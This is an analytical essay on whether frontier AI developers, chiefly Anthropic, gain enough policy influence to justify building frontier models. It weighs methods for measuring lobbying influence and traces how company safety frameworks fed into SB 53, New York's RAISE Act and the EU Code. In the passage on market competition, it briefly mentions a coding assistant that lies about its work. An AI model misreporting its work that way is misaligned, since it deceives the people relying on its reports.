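# A Seat at the Table: Does Policy Influence Justify Building Frontier AI?

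## What the argument claims and what would have to be true

Some people who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe use the seat-at-the-table argument to defend building it. They think that governments listen to the companies that build the most capable models, and that a company that takes the danger seriously should therefore build such models too, so that it can press for better rules. Most of the debate concerns Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

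A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes legal duties for a similar group, the companies with the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers by any definition. A company that stops training stronger models soon ceases to be one.

Only governments can set rules for the whole industry with the force of law, as Anthropic's *Policy* page acknowledges, and the rules come from many places. In the United States, Congress can legislate and the president can issue executive orders, but several states have already passed laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all aim to make frontier developers more open about catastrophic risks. A federal law could override, or preempt, such state laws. The European Union has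 its AI Act and an accompanying Code of Practice. Two technical bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, test models before release. Governments also impose export controls, which limit sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. They also collect voluntary commitments, which are public promises that companies can break without legal penalty.

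Access is easy to confuse with influence. A company has access when the people writing a rule consult it, invite it or show it drafts, but it has influence only when the rule differs from the one they would have written without it. A company can testify, meet ministers and comment on every draft without influencing a rule that would have been the same anyway. Any claim of influence therefore depends on what would have happened if the developer had not existed or had not taken part.

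### How people put it

The everyday version of the argument is that regulators give a big company's opinion more weight than a small company's or an activist's, so it is good if some of the big companies care about safety. People make this argument mostly in conversation and on internet forums. Some people who work on AI safety have used it, and others cannot recall hearing it.

Companies are more guarded in print. The nearest thing to an official version is a line in the charter OpenAI published in 2018. The charter concerns artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most valuable work. OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to deal with the technology's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". That is a strong claim about what works, though not quite the claim that governments ignore everyone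 else.

Anthropic still refers readers to its March 2023 essay, *Core views on AI safety*, to explain why it exists, and the essay barely mentions policy access. It mainly argues that safety research needs large models, because the worst safety problems might appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, someone would have to prove it, and Anthropic expected that only work on large models could supply the proof. In the worst scenario, where nobody can make powerful AI safe, the company saw its job as sounding the alarm so that the world's institutions could stop dangerous systems from being developed. This is a case for being in a position to provide evidence and warnings, which is different from lobbying.

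Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made policy a more regular part of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the founders meant to build carefully, publish their safety methods and advocate for "appropriate societal guardrails", and so leave the overall risk from AI lower than if the company had never existed. He adds that the leading company can pull others upward with more force. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' character, makes a similar argument. It states that commercial success pays for frontier research and gives the company a greater impact on the field, "including policy issues and industry norms".

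The policy writer Anton Leicht, an outside observer, makes the claim most bluntly. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, an essay from late 2025, he wrote that a company simply has to stay at the frontier to stay relevant to any conversation, especially if it lacks the market value of a tech giant. Anthropic's "ability to stay in the room", he wrote, depends on continued frontier performance. If Leicht is right, a company can keep its seat at the table only by staying at the frontier with every generation of models.

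### What a developer could bring

The most obvious asset is access to policymakers. Amodei testified before US senators in July 2023, when Anthropic was the smallest, youngest and least well-financed of the frontier companies, as TIME's *Inside Anthropic* profile recounted a year later. The company's size alone therefore does not explain why he was invited.

A developer may also have technical credibility, because its staff see things that outsiders do not. Anthropic says it has a "front-row seat" to the technology, and OpenAI's *Public policy* page says the company's direct lobbying gives policymakers insight into AI and its effects on society. Leicht rates technical credibility as the most valuable asset. Anthropic publishes data on how people use its models and how the models affect jobs, and he thinks policy debates badly lack such facts. Credibility also depends on trust. Sam Altman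 of OpenAI had given warnings much like Amodei's, but according to TIME, many people in AI safety trusted Amodei more because Anthropic had held back its first Claude model when it could have released it. This is awkward for the argument, because it recommends staying in front and Amodei earned that trust by not racing.

The third asset is industry cover. A legislator who proposes a safety bill will hear that it would kill the industry, and that claim is harder to defend when a frontier developer supports the bill. Leicht says the reasoning behind closed doors is that if Anthropic can live with a bill, it can't be that toxic. A company can provide this cover without any special knowledge, as long as it is a business with something to lose.

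Last, a developer might raise an alarm that people believe. Safety advocates often expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", a small disaster or near miss that shows what a larger one would look like. Somebody has to recognise the event and trace it to AI. Leicht thinks frontier developers are among the very few who could, since they hold the usage records and have some commercial reason not to cry wolf. (He also thinks a company that lobbies hard will find its alarms discounted.)

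Two episodes from 2026 point in opposite directions on this. In February, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its safety framework, the published policy listing which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company had hoped to take evidence of dangerous capabilities to governments and persuade them to act, but this mostly did not happen. On biological weapons, its models did well enough on the quick tests that Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in.

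Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, then found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems, browsers and other software. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that policymakers had been hard to convince for years and that many were now more open to acting. So a warning from a frontier developer can make policymakers more willing to act. This one did so because a company had built a dangerous model, and anyone who counts the warning as a benefit of building has to count the danger as well.

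### The chain of premises

For any of this to justify building frontier AI, five things have to be true:

1. A position at the frontier gives a developer access.
2. Access gives it influence.
3. It uses the influence for safety.
4. People without a frontier model could not have had the same influence.
5. The gain is larger than the cost of building.

Any one of these can fail while the rest hold. Access, for example, can fail because a good model does not make up for bad relations with whoever holds office. By late 2025 Anthropic was plainly at the frontier, yet it was not invited to a high-level White House event on AI, and David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, criticised it in public. Leicht attributes the friction to the distance Anthropic kept from the Trump administration.

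Access without influence is probably the most common failure, and the hardest for those with access to notice. In its February 2026 review, Anthropic conceded that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level" after years of testimony and meetings. Even when bills pass, it can be unclear whether access made the difference. Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, but Leicht, who is not hostile to the company, suspects that SB 53 would have passed anyway. Both could be right, since Anthropic may have helped a bill that would have passed without it, but help counts as influence only if it changed the outcome.

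Even if the influence is real, it may serve the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that critics have accused his company, Anthropic, of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation away from the public interest and toward the interest of the regulated industry. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He agrees with Amodei that competition is pushing the industry toward the worst outcomes, but disputes whether the industry should police itself.

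Policy influence can go wrong even if everyone involved is honest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if careful developers paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes this as a collective action problem, and it may well be one. But a company that believes this argument will tend to see a rule that would make it lose its lead as bad for safety, and will lobby against the rule in good faith.

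People who make the argument say the least about the premise that outside experts could not have won the same rule. An outside expert is a scientist, evaluator, former employee or advocate who takes part in policy without building a frontier model. If such people could have won the rule, the developer's seat added nothing, even if the developer behaved well. The best reason to think they could not is the 2023 argument that some evidence exists only inside the companies. Anthropic argued then that even ordinary paid access to a large model is not enough for a lot of safety research.

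That reason has weakened, partly because of Anthropic's own actions. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and by November it had begun working with some. An evaluator working inside the company can see much of what the developer sees. A defender can answer that evaluators have this access only because a developer is willing to grant it. A law could require unwilling developers to do the same, but someone would have to get it passed.

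Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more pull, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A developer therefore cannot easily gain influence by leading without also speeding up the field. How much that acceleration matters depends on an assumption that Askell and colleagues spell out. They call Anthropic's strategy a calculated bet that powerful AI is coming regardless, in which case it is better to have safety-focused companies at the front. One more careful developer adds little danger if that is true, but a lot if an additional strong competitor makes all the others hurry.

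A person can find every step of this argument plausible and still have reason to doubt the conclusion, because moderate doubts accumulate. Someone who gives each of the five premises a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 0.33 (0.8 to the fifth power). With 0.9 for each premise, the result is about 0.59. These numbers are only an illustration, and most of the premises are matters of degree.

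### How much the argument has to prove

The argument can mean two things. The strong version is that rule makers listen only to developers, which by definition rules out any influence from outsiders. One clear case of a scientist or campaigner who changed a major rule without owning a model is enough to refute it. The weak version is that rule makers listen to developers more than to others, which leaves open how much influence outsiders have. Such cases don't refute this version, but anyone who defends it needs to estimate how much more officials listen to developers, and on which rules.

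It also matters whether policy influence is a sufficient justification or a contributing one. If it is sufficient, it outweighs the downsides of building even without other benefits. If it contributes, it is one of several benefits, which may include safety research and useful products. Anthropic treats policy as a contributing reason in its core views and in the constitution, so a critic who refutes only the claim of sufficiency has refuted a claim Anthropic does not make in those documents. But a defender of the weaker claim who answers doubts about policy by pointing to research, and doubts about research by pointing to policy, has not shown that either one offsets any of the downsides.

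### The difference from a race to the top

Anthropic's better-known theory is the race to the top, in which one developer's good safety practice puts pressure on rivals and lawmakers to adopt it. The pressure comes mainly from the market. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies take an interest in the practice after a few such conversations. This can happen without any official's involvement. The seat-at-the-table argument is about influencing officials, and it could hold even if no rival copied Anthropic's practices.

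One of the two theories can also succeed in practice while the other fails, and by Anthropic's own account that happened. Its February 2026 review reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months, while the plan to persuade governments with evidence from the frontier largely failed. The theories overlap where lawmakers turn a company's practice into law.

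A race to the top cannot replace rules. Steven Adler (2025), in *Don't rely on a race to the top*, distinguishes pressure to be safer from making sure that nobody acts unsafely. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Adler concludes that competition needs to be backed by legal minimum standards, so the question is again who can get those standards enacted.

Claims about copying also depend on what would have happened anyway. In *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a forum post with excerpts from a discussion among the company's founders, Jack Clark says that other companies cloned Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, almost immediately. A commenter who had worked on similar tests in 2022 remembered his own team having the idea, though he said it might have spread from Anthropic. If insiders in a small field cannot agree on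 who copied whom, it will be no easier to establish who influenced a legislature.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

The best records are of access to policymakers. Witness lists, summit invitations and testing agreements show which companies had access, and comparing companies' access before and after a change of government shows whether they got it by building frontier AI or through politics.

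Showing that a developer influenced a policy requires dated drafts. The useful cases are those where a company asked for a specific change in writing, later drafts show whether the text changed, and the record shows who else was asking. Cases where safety and profit conflicted help show whom the influence served, such as when a developer backed a rule that would cost it money or weakened one that would have bound it. The evidence should cover military contracts and export controls on chips as well as state bills, because a developer's commercial interest differs in each.

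The premise about outsiders needs a different kind of evidence, which is what people have achieved without building a frontier model. These people include today's evaluators and advocates, as well as the atomic scientists who built the bomb and then tried to shape policy on it after 1945.

Legislative records cannot show how much harm a careful developer has done by building frontier AI. That depends on whether its presence made its rivals move faster, and on how dangerous the extra speed was. So even if Anthropic helped to pass every law it says it did, a reader would not know whether the harm outweighed the benefit.

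## How to tell whether a company changed a rule

Political scientists have spent decades trying to measure whether lobbying changes policy, mostly in areas like pollution, transport and trade. They use four main methods. None directly shows what the rule would have been without the lobbyist, so researchers have to infer it from what they can observe.

Dür (2008) explains in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* why it is hard to tell whether a company changed a rule. A company can lobby officials directly, campaign for public support, help choose who holds office, or matter so much to the economy that officials anticipate its wishes. It can act before a proposal exists, during the negotiations or after the rule is in force. A company that gets nothing it asked for may still have stopped a rival lobby from getting something worse for the company.

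### The four methods

In process tracing, a researcher follows one provision through its drafts and works out who asked for what, whom they met, how officials responded and when the text changed. The researcher needs dated drafts and interviews, and must seriously consider rival explanations. Suppose a company writes on 1 March to ask for the removal of a penalty, and the draft of 15 March no longer includes it. The timing is consistent with the company having influenced the change, but the bill's sponsor might already have promised a trade group in February that the penalty would be removed.

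Dür thinks process tracing tends to understate influence, because lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the record and researchers can mistake missing evidence for a lack of influence. Researchers also rely heavily on interviews with lobbyists and officials, who may have reasons to slant their accounts. Even when the facts are clear, people disagree about what counts as influence. Dür describes an oil companies' forum that successfully opposed a European fund for compensating victims of oil pollution. The researcher who studied the case thought the forum had not been very influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks a group that got what it wanted should count as highly influential.

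Preference attainment means comparing the outcome with what each party wanted, preferably across many issues. It can detect secret lobbying, because any effect should show in the rule even if the lobbying itself was hidden. But a company that changed the rule gets the same score as one that happened to agree with the majority, so the method tends to overstate influence. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied 19 US transport rules at the stage before an agency publishes a proposal. Of 133 people and groups who had commented, 91 got a shift in the direction they wanted, and 68 of those 91 wanted less regulation. Some of those shifts could have happened because the agency had already lost interest in regulating, so Yackee also asked the commenters about their private contacts with officials.

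The score also depends on what would apply if no new rule passed. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that assessments of lobbying success depend on whether researchers account for this fallback. A company that wanted no law and got a weak one did worse than the fallback but much better than a tough first draft, so whoever reports the result can pick the comparison that suits them.

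Researchers using the attributed influence method ask participants or expert observers who had influence. The method is easy to use and covers every channel at once, but it measures reputation for influence. Lobby groups may boast to impress their members, or play down their success to avoid provoking opponents. In European trade policy, campaigners and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power. Experts may repeat accepted beliefs such as "big companies are powerful". That belief is close to the main premise of the seat-at-the-table argument, so a survey of experts is a poor way to test that premise. Amodei's and Leicht's judgements about Anthropic's part in SB 53 are both examples of attributed influence.

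Text comparison uses software to measure how closely drafts, comments and final rules resemble each other, and it can handle thousands of documents. Costa, Desmarais and Hird (2019) used it in *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* to see whose scientific references ended up in the analyses behind air pollution rules. They found the strongest effects for members of Congress and industry groups.

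A small change in wording can make a large change in law, as when a legislator changes the number in a threshold. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) tested how well software detects such changes. They read pairs of draft and final duties from US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules and asked whether a regulated party would have to behave differently. Working separately, they agreed closely, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The software scored 0.14 against their joint verdict. In one group of heavily discussed duties, the software classed 58 as merely edited, and the readers reduced that number to 15.

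Dür recommends combining methods, partly because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. He admits that nobody has a good rule for what to do when the methods give different results.

### What research on US rulemaking has found

Most of this work concerns rules that federal agencies write to fill in the details of statutes. An agency usually publishes a draft, takes written comments and then issues a final rule. Anyone may comment, but *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) points out that this right to participate is not a right to influence the rule. AI laws have so far come mainly from legislatures, so the findings apply to them only partly.

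The best-known study, *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on final rules and that other commenters did not. That influence was greater when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments.

Later research found a similar pattern at other stages. Haeder and Yackee's *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations sent to the White House budget office for review. Rules were more likely to change there when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes research by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters on 90 EPA rules about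 toxic substances. Regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings.

*Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) examined a random sample of 98 policy issues from 1998 to 2002. Business usually faced opposition, and when it did, it was less likely than citizen groups to reach its goals. It had the advantage in the rare cases that nobody else cared about. So a frontier developer may have more influence over an obscure testing standard than over a well-known bill.

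Fan and Yao's EPA study is the most useful warning against assuming that a company caused a change it asked for. They followed 12,243 separate duties from draft to final rule. Of the duties that at least five commenters had addressed, 69% changed, but so did 51.5% of those addressed by fewer than five. When the researchers compared duties within the same rule, they could no longer tell whether comments made any difference. Drafts change for many reasons, including second thoughts inside the agency, White House review and the threat of lawsuits.

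### The study of comments on AI

One study deals with AI directly. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI from 10 agencies. They dropped very short comments, duplicates and campaign letters, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, sorted the commenters into six types, and compared the types, adjusting for comment length.

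Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did for the same length of text. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited far more legal and government sources than individual firms did, possibly because firms leave that work to the associations.

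The researchers also wrongly expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often. More than half of all commenters cited themselves at least once, but 38 organisations, including civil society groups and universities as well as companies, accounted for 55% of the self-citations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses mostly act as "issue advocates", who narrow an official's choices, while civil society groups act more like "honest brokers", who widen them. This conclusion goes a bit beyond their data, because they counted sources without examining how each comment used them. They also say they don't know what effect the citations had on regulators. Many of the proposals never became rules, so there was no outcome to measure.

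For the seat-at-the-table argument, the study is mild evidence that industry is not the main supplier of documented facts. The evidence is only mild because the business category covers every kind of firm, and a frontier developer's most valuable information may be internal data with no source to cite. A company can also share what it knows in a meeting.

### An endorsement in numbers

Some invented numbers show how a good record and real influence come apart. Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of becoming law, and a frontier developer's endorsement raises that to 65%. The endorsement adds five percentage points. If the bill passes, the company can truthfully say that it helped, but the odds are still 12 to 1 that the bill would have passed anyway. (Out of 100 such bills, 65 pass with the endorsement, and 60 of those would have passed without it, assuming that the endorsement never does harm.)

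A company that endorses ten bills that are all certain to pass will have a perfect record without having influenced any of them. If a company instead backs ten long shots and raises each one's chance of passing from 5% to 20%, two will pass on average. That looks like a poor record, but without the company the average would have been half a bill.

Reliably detecting a five-point effect by counting wins, such as a 65% success rate instead of 60%, would take roughly 1,500 endorsed bills and as many similar bills without an endorsement. There have been only a handful of bills on frontier AI, so the remaining option is to study individual cases closely.

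A company may also endorse a bill only after it has been weakened. Suppose the original bill was worth 100 units and had a 60% chance of passing, for an expected value of 60. If the company's amendments remove a tenth of the bill's safety value and its support raises the chance of passage to 65%, the expected value falls to 58.5. The company has made a law more likely but left the public slightly worse off. If the amendments had removed only a twentieth of the value, the expected value would have been 61.75, and the deal would have been worth making.

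### Common errors

An invitation doesn't show that a company influenced a rule, and even a written reply from officials proves little more than access. Tran and colleagues report that Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments, particularly those from well-resourced groups, to build a record that will stand up in court.

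People also tend to credit one actor with the work of many. In *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns, Devin Judge-Lord argues that researchers should examine the whole lobbying coalition, because its technical letters, mass petitions and friendly legislators all serve the same effort. In research she discusses in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Maraam Dwidar finds that agencies are especially likely to change rules for coalitions of diverse organisations. If a developer, a union and a parents' group all back a bill that passes, each can claim credit for the whole law.

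The counterfactual test can also understate a developer's influence. If either of two supporters would have been enough to change a rule, removing one changes nothing, so the test gives both zero credit. It then helps to ask what the developer supplied that its allies could not, such as support from within the industry that made the rule easier for officials to back.

A list of the laws that a company supported leaves out its influence on proposals that were never introduced, including any bad bill it quietly stopped. Six of the 19 transport rules in Yackee's study never reached a formal proposal, and she found suggestive evidence that private lobbying helped to stop such rules. Lobbyists may not even have to ask. Dür gives the example of European farm policy, where officials are likely to anticipate the farm lobby's reaction before they propose a reform.

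### Private positions

A company's public letters may not match what its lobbyists say in meetings. Private contact is common. Almost 40% of the participants in Yackee's survey had communicated with officials about the rule outside their written comments, usually face to face. About half of those thought this contact had made a moderate or large difference.

During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, a commenter on an internet forum wrote that a few people in Washington and the EU had told him Anthropic and other companies were more hostile to regulation in private than in public. Another commenter said they had heard similar things.

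This is weak evidence, because the sources are anonymous and the allegation includes no meeting, date, official or proposal that anyone could check. The commenter already had a low opinion of Anthropic's policy work. He had asked his sources to go on the record about who said what and where, and they had declined. The second commenter may have heard the same rumour from the same people. But people who deal with AI companies for a living have good reasons to stay anonymous even when telling the truth, so their refusal doesn't show that the story is false. The sensible response is to look for better evidence, such as emails released under public records laws, officials' meeting logs, marked-up drafts, or former staff who will speak under their own names. Such evidence could also help a company by showing that it pushed harder for a rule in private than it dared to in public.

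### Questions for any case

1. What did the company ask for, in what words and on what date?
2. Did the text change afterwards in a way that alters what somebody has to do?
3. Who else wanted the same change, and who asked first?
4. How likely was the rule to pass without the company, and what would have applied if it had failed?
5. What did the company get in return for its support?
6. Is there any record of what it said in private?
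7. Could someone without a frontier model have made the same difference?

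## Company safety policies that were written into law

The best evidence for the seat-at-the-table argument is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. In it, the company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and to stop training stronger ones if its safeguards fell behind. Two years later, California required every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York passed a similar law, and the European Union's Code of Practice contains much the same duty. How much credit Anthropic deserves depends on where the idea came from and how much of it these rules kept.

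### The first policy and its source

Anthropic sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modeled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Its 2023 models were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive unaided. Anthropic promised not to train a level 3 model until its security was likely to keep out criminals and terrorists, and not to release one until expert testers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. It also promised to pause if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

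The policy was specific enough for someone to catch the company breaking it. It committed Anthropic to repeating its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and to planning its finances so that it could afford a pause. Only the board could change the policy, after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company.

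Most of the basic idea came from ARC Evals, now called METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and has never built a frontier model. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, describes the idea in five parts: limits on what a model may be able to do before further training becomes unsafe, protections, tests, a plan for pausing, and some way for outsiders to check. Anthropic's policy has all five. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its policy, and METR credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the thinking.

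Anthropic supplied the safety levels and much of the detail, and it was the first company to adopt such a policy. No outside expert could have adopted one, because a nonprofit can't promise to pause the training of models it isn't training. But another frontier developer could have been first, and ARC Evals was consulting several parties at the time.

Officials also took up responsible scaling early, within weeks of the first company policy. By late October 2023, METR's page linked to a California state senator's press release and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, both of which discussed the idea. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Officials did not need years of company practice to notice the idea, though a working example probably made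 it easier to defend.

METR never expected voluntary policies to be enough. It hoped they would be practice for regulation, and that governments could later adopt the tested methods and hire people who had used them.

### The race to the top

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded risks from low to critical and ruled out releasing any model that still scored above medium after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. Sixteen companies promised such frameworks at the Seoul AI summit that month, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve that had published one.

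Anthropic had hoped for this. In its 2023 announcement, it suggested that if policies like its own became standard, they could start a "race to the top". If a company can't train its next model until it solves a safety problem, it has a commercial reason to solve it. That reason is much weaker if the company can go ahead anyway.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepts that competition fixes some faults. In *Don't rely on a race to the top*, he describes OpenAI and Anthropic both struggling with models that users found untrustworthy, and a chief executive promising fixes on a Sunday. He also wants legal minimum standards, because a catastrophe can come from the least careful developer even if most developers improve. He calls this the adoption problem. He notes that Anthropic has never, to his knowledge, claimed that a race to the top was enough.

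Rinehart (2026) is more optimistic about competition. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies powerful incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means making models do what people intend. That is plausible for faults that customers run into, since a business whose coding assistant lies about its work can switch to a rival. But customers have little reason to pay extra for protection against disasters that would mostly hit other people, which are the ones safety frameworks address. Adler has the better argument on those risks.

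It is also unclear how much Anthropic's example led other companies to adopt similar policies. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit, so government pressure could explain the timing equally well.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it takes more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign it must still meet the Act's duties.

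Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter write a framework, assess each model's risks and go ahead only if they judge those risks acceptable. They send the framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill, notes that these disclosures go privately to an agency, while California requires less detail but makes companies publish it. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine a company that breaks it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

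California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025) requires these large developers to publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how they test for catastrophic risk, protect unreleased models from theft and use outside assessors. They must follow the framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law took effect in January 2026.

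New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, the act uses California's thresholds and the same language on frameworks. It gives developers less time to report incidents than California does. Large developers must also register with a new state office and, if privately held, name anyone who owns 5% or more of the company. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027.

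| Duty | Where it first appeared | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | ARC Evals' proposal and Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Yes, for the AI Office | Yes, in public | Yes, in public |
| Hold back a model if the risk is too high | ARC Evals' proposal and Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Yes, by the company's own criteria | No | No |
| Report on each new model | Model cards, which researchers proposed in 2019 | Yes, for the AI Office | Yes, in public | Yes, in public |
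| Send summaries of risks from internal use | SB 53, 2025 | No separate summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months |
| Report serious incidents to government | EU AI Act and California's SB 1047, 2024 | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
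| Protect whistleblowers | SB 1047, 2024 | Promise not to retaliate | Yes, for staff who handle safety risks | No separate section |
| Pay a fine for violations | Legislators | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | Up to $1 million each | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

The frameworks and model reports came from what companies were already doing. Legislators and their advisers added the deadlines and fines. Neither state made the pause a legal duty, although Anthropic had described it to the British government as perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy.

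In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all were reporting enough. The bill's sponsors used the same fact to defend it, writing that its requirements were minimal compared to what companies were already doing voluntarily, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). This earlier voluntary practice is the strongest evidence that developers influenced the law. It was hard to claim that the duty was impossible when several competing companies were already meeting it. It also means that the law demanded little new from those companies.

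### Who wanted what

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the EU Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing doesn't show that a company wanted strong terms. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Commission to weaken the Code before committing to it.

The companies split more clearly on SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, saying it would "formalize practices" that many frontier companies already followed (Anthropic, 2025). Four weeks earlier, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had written to Governor Gavin Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to count companies that followed certain federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. Google opposed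 the bill partly through trade groups, including Chamber of Progress, of which it was a member. That August, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

The bill had become much weaker by the time Anthropic endorsed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists 13 changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. They removed independent audits (which would have started in 2030), whistleblower protections for contractors, and the attorney general's power to update who the law covers. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

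Legislators also narrowed what counts as an incident. In California, the theft of a frontier model from a developer is reportable only once it leads to death or injury, whereas the EU Code can require a report of the theft itself within five days.

The public evidence suggests that trade groups had more to do with these changes than Anthropic did. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations thanked the legislature for its recent improvements to the bill and asked for more, including 60 days to correct any violation before a fine. Anthropic publicly asked for changes in the opposite direction. Three days after the amendments of 5 September, which included the change to the attorney general's powers, it wrote that regulators should be able to update the rules. It also wanted developers to disclose more about their tests, although legislators had just simplified those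 disclosures. It did not ask legislators to restore the audits, however, and the public evidence does not show what its lobbyists said in private.

OpenAI may have got part of what it wanted. The enacted law lets the state accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are about as strict or stricter. This is much narrower than Lehane's request. OpenAI was also not alone in wanting federal and state rules to fit together, as Anthropic said in its endorsement that it preferred federal rules.

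New York's bill changed even more. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. That version also allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement, which she signed on 27 March 2026, kept the 72-hour deadline but dropped the prohibition and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Because New York largely adopted California's text, anyone who had won concessions on SB 53 got most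 of them in New York too.

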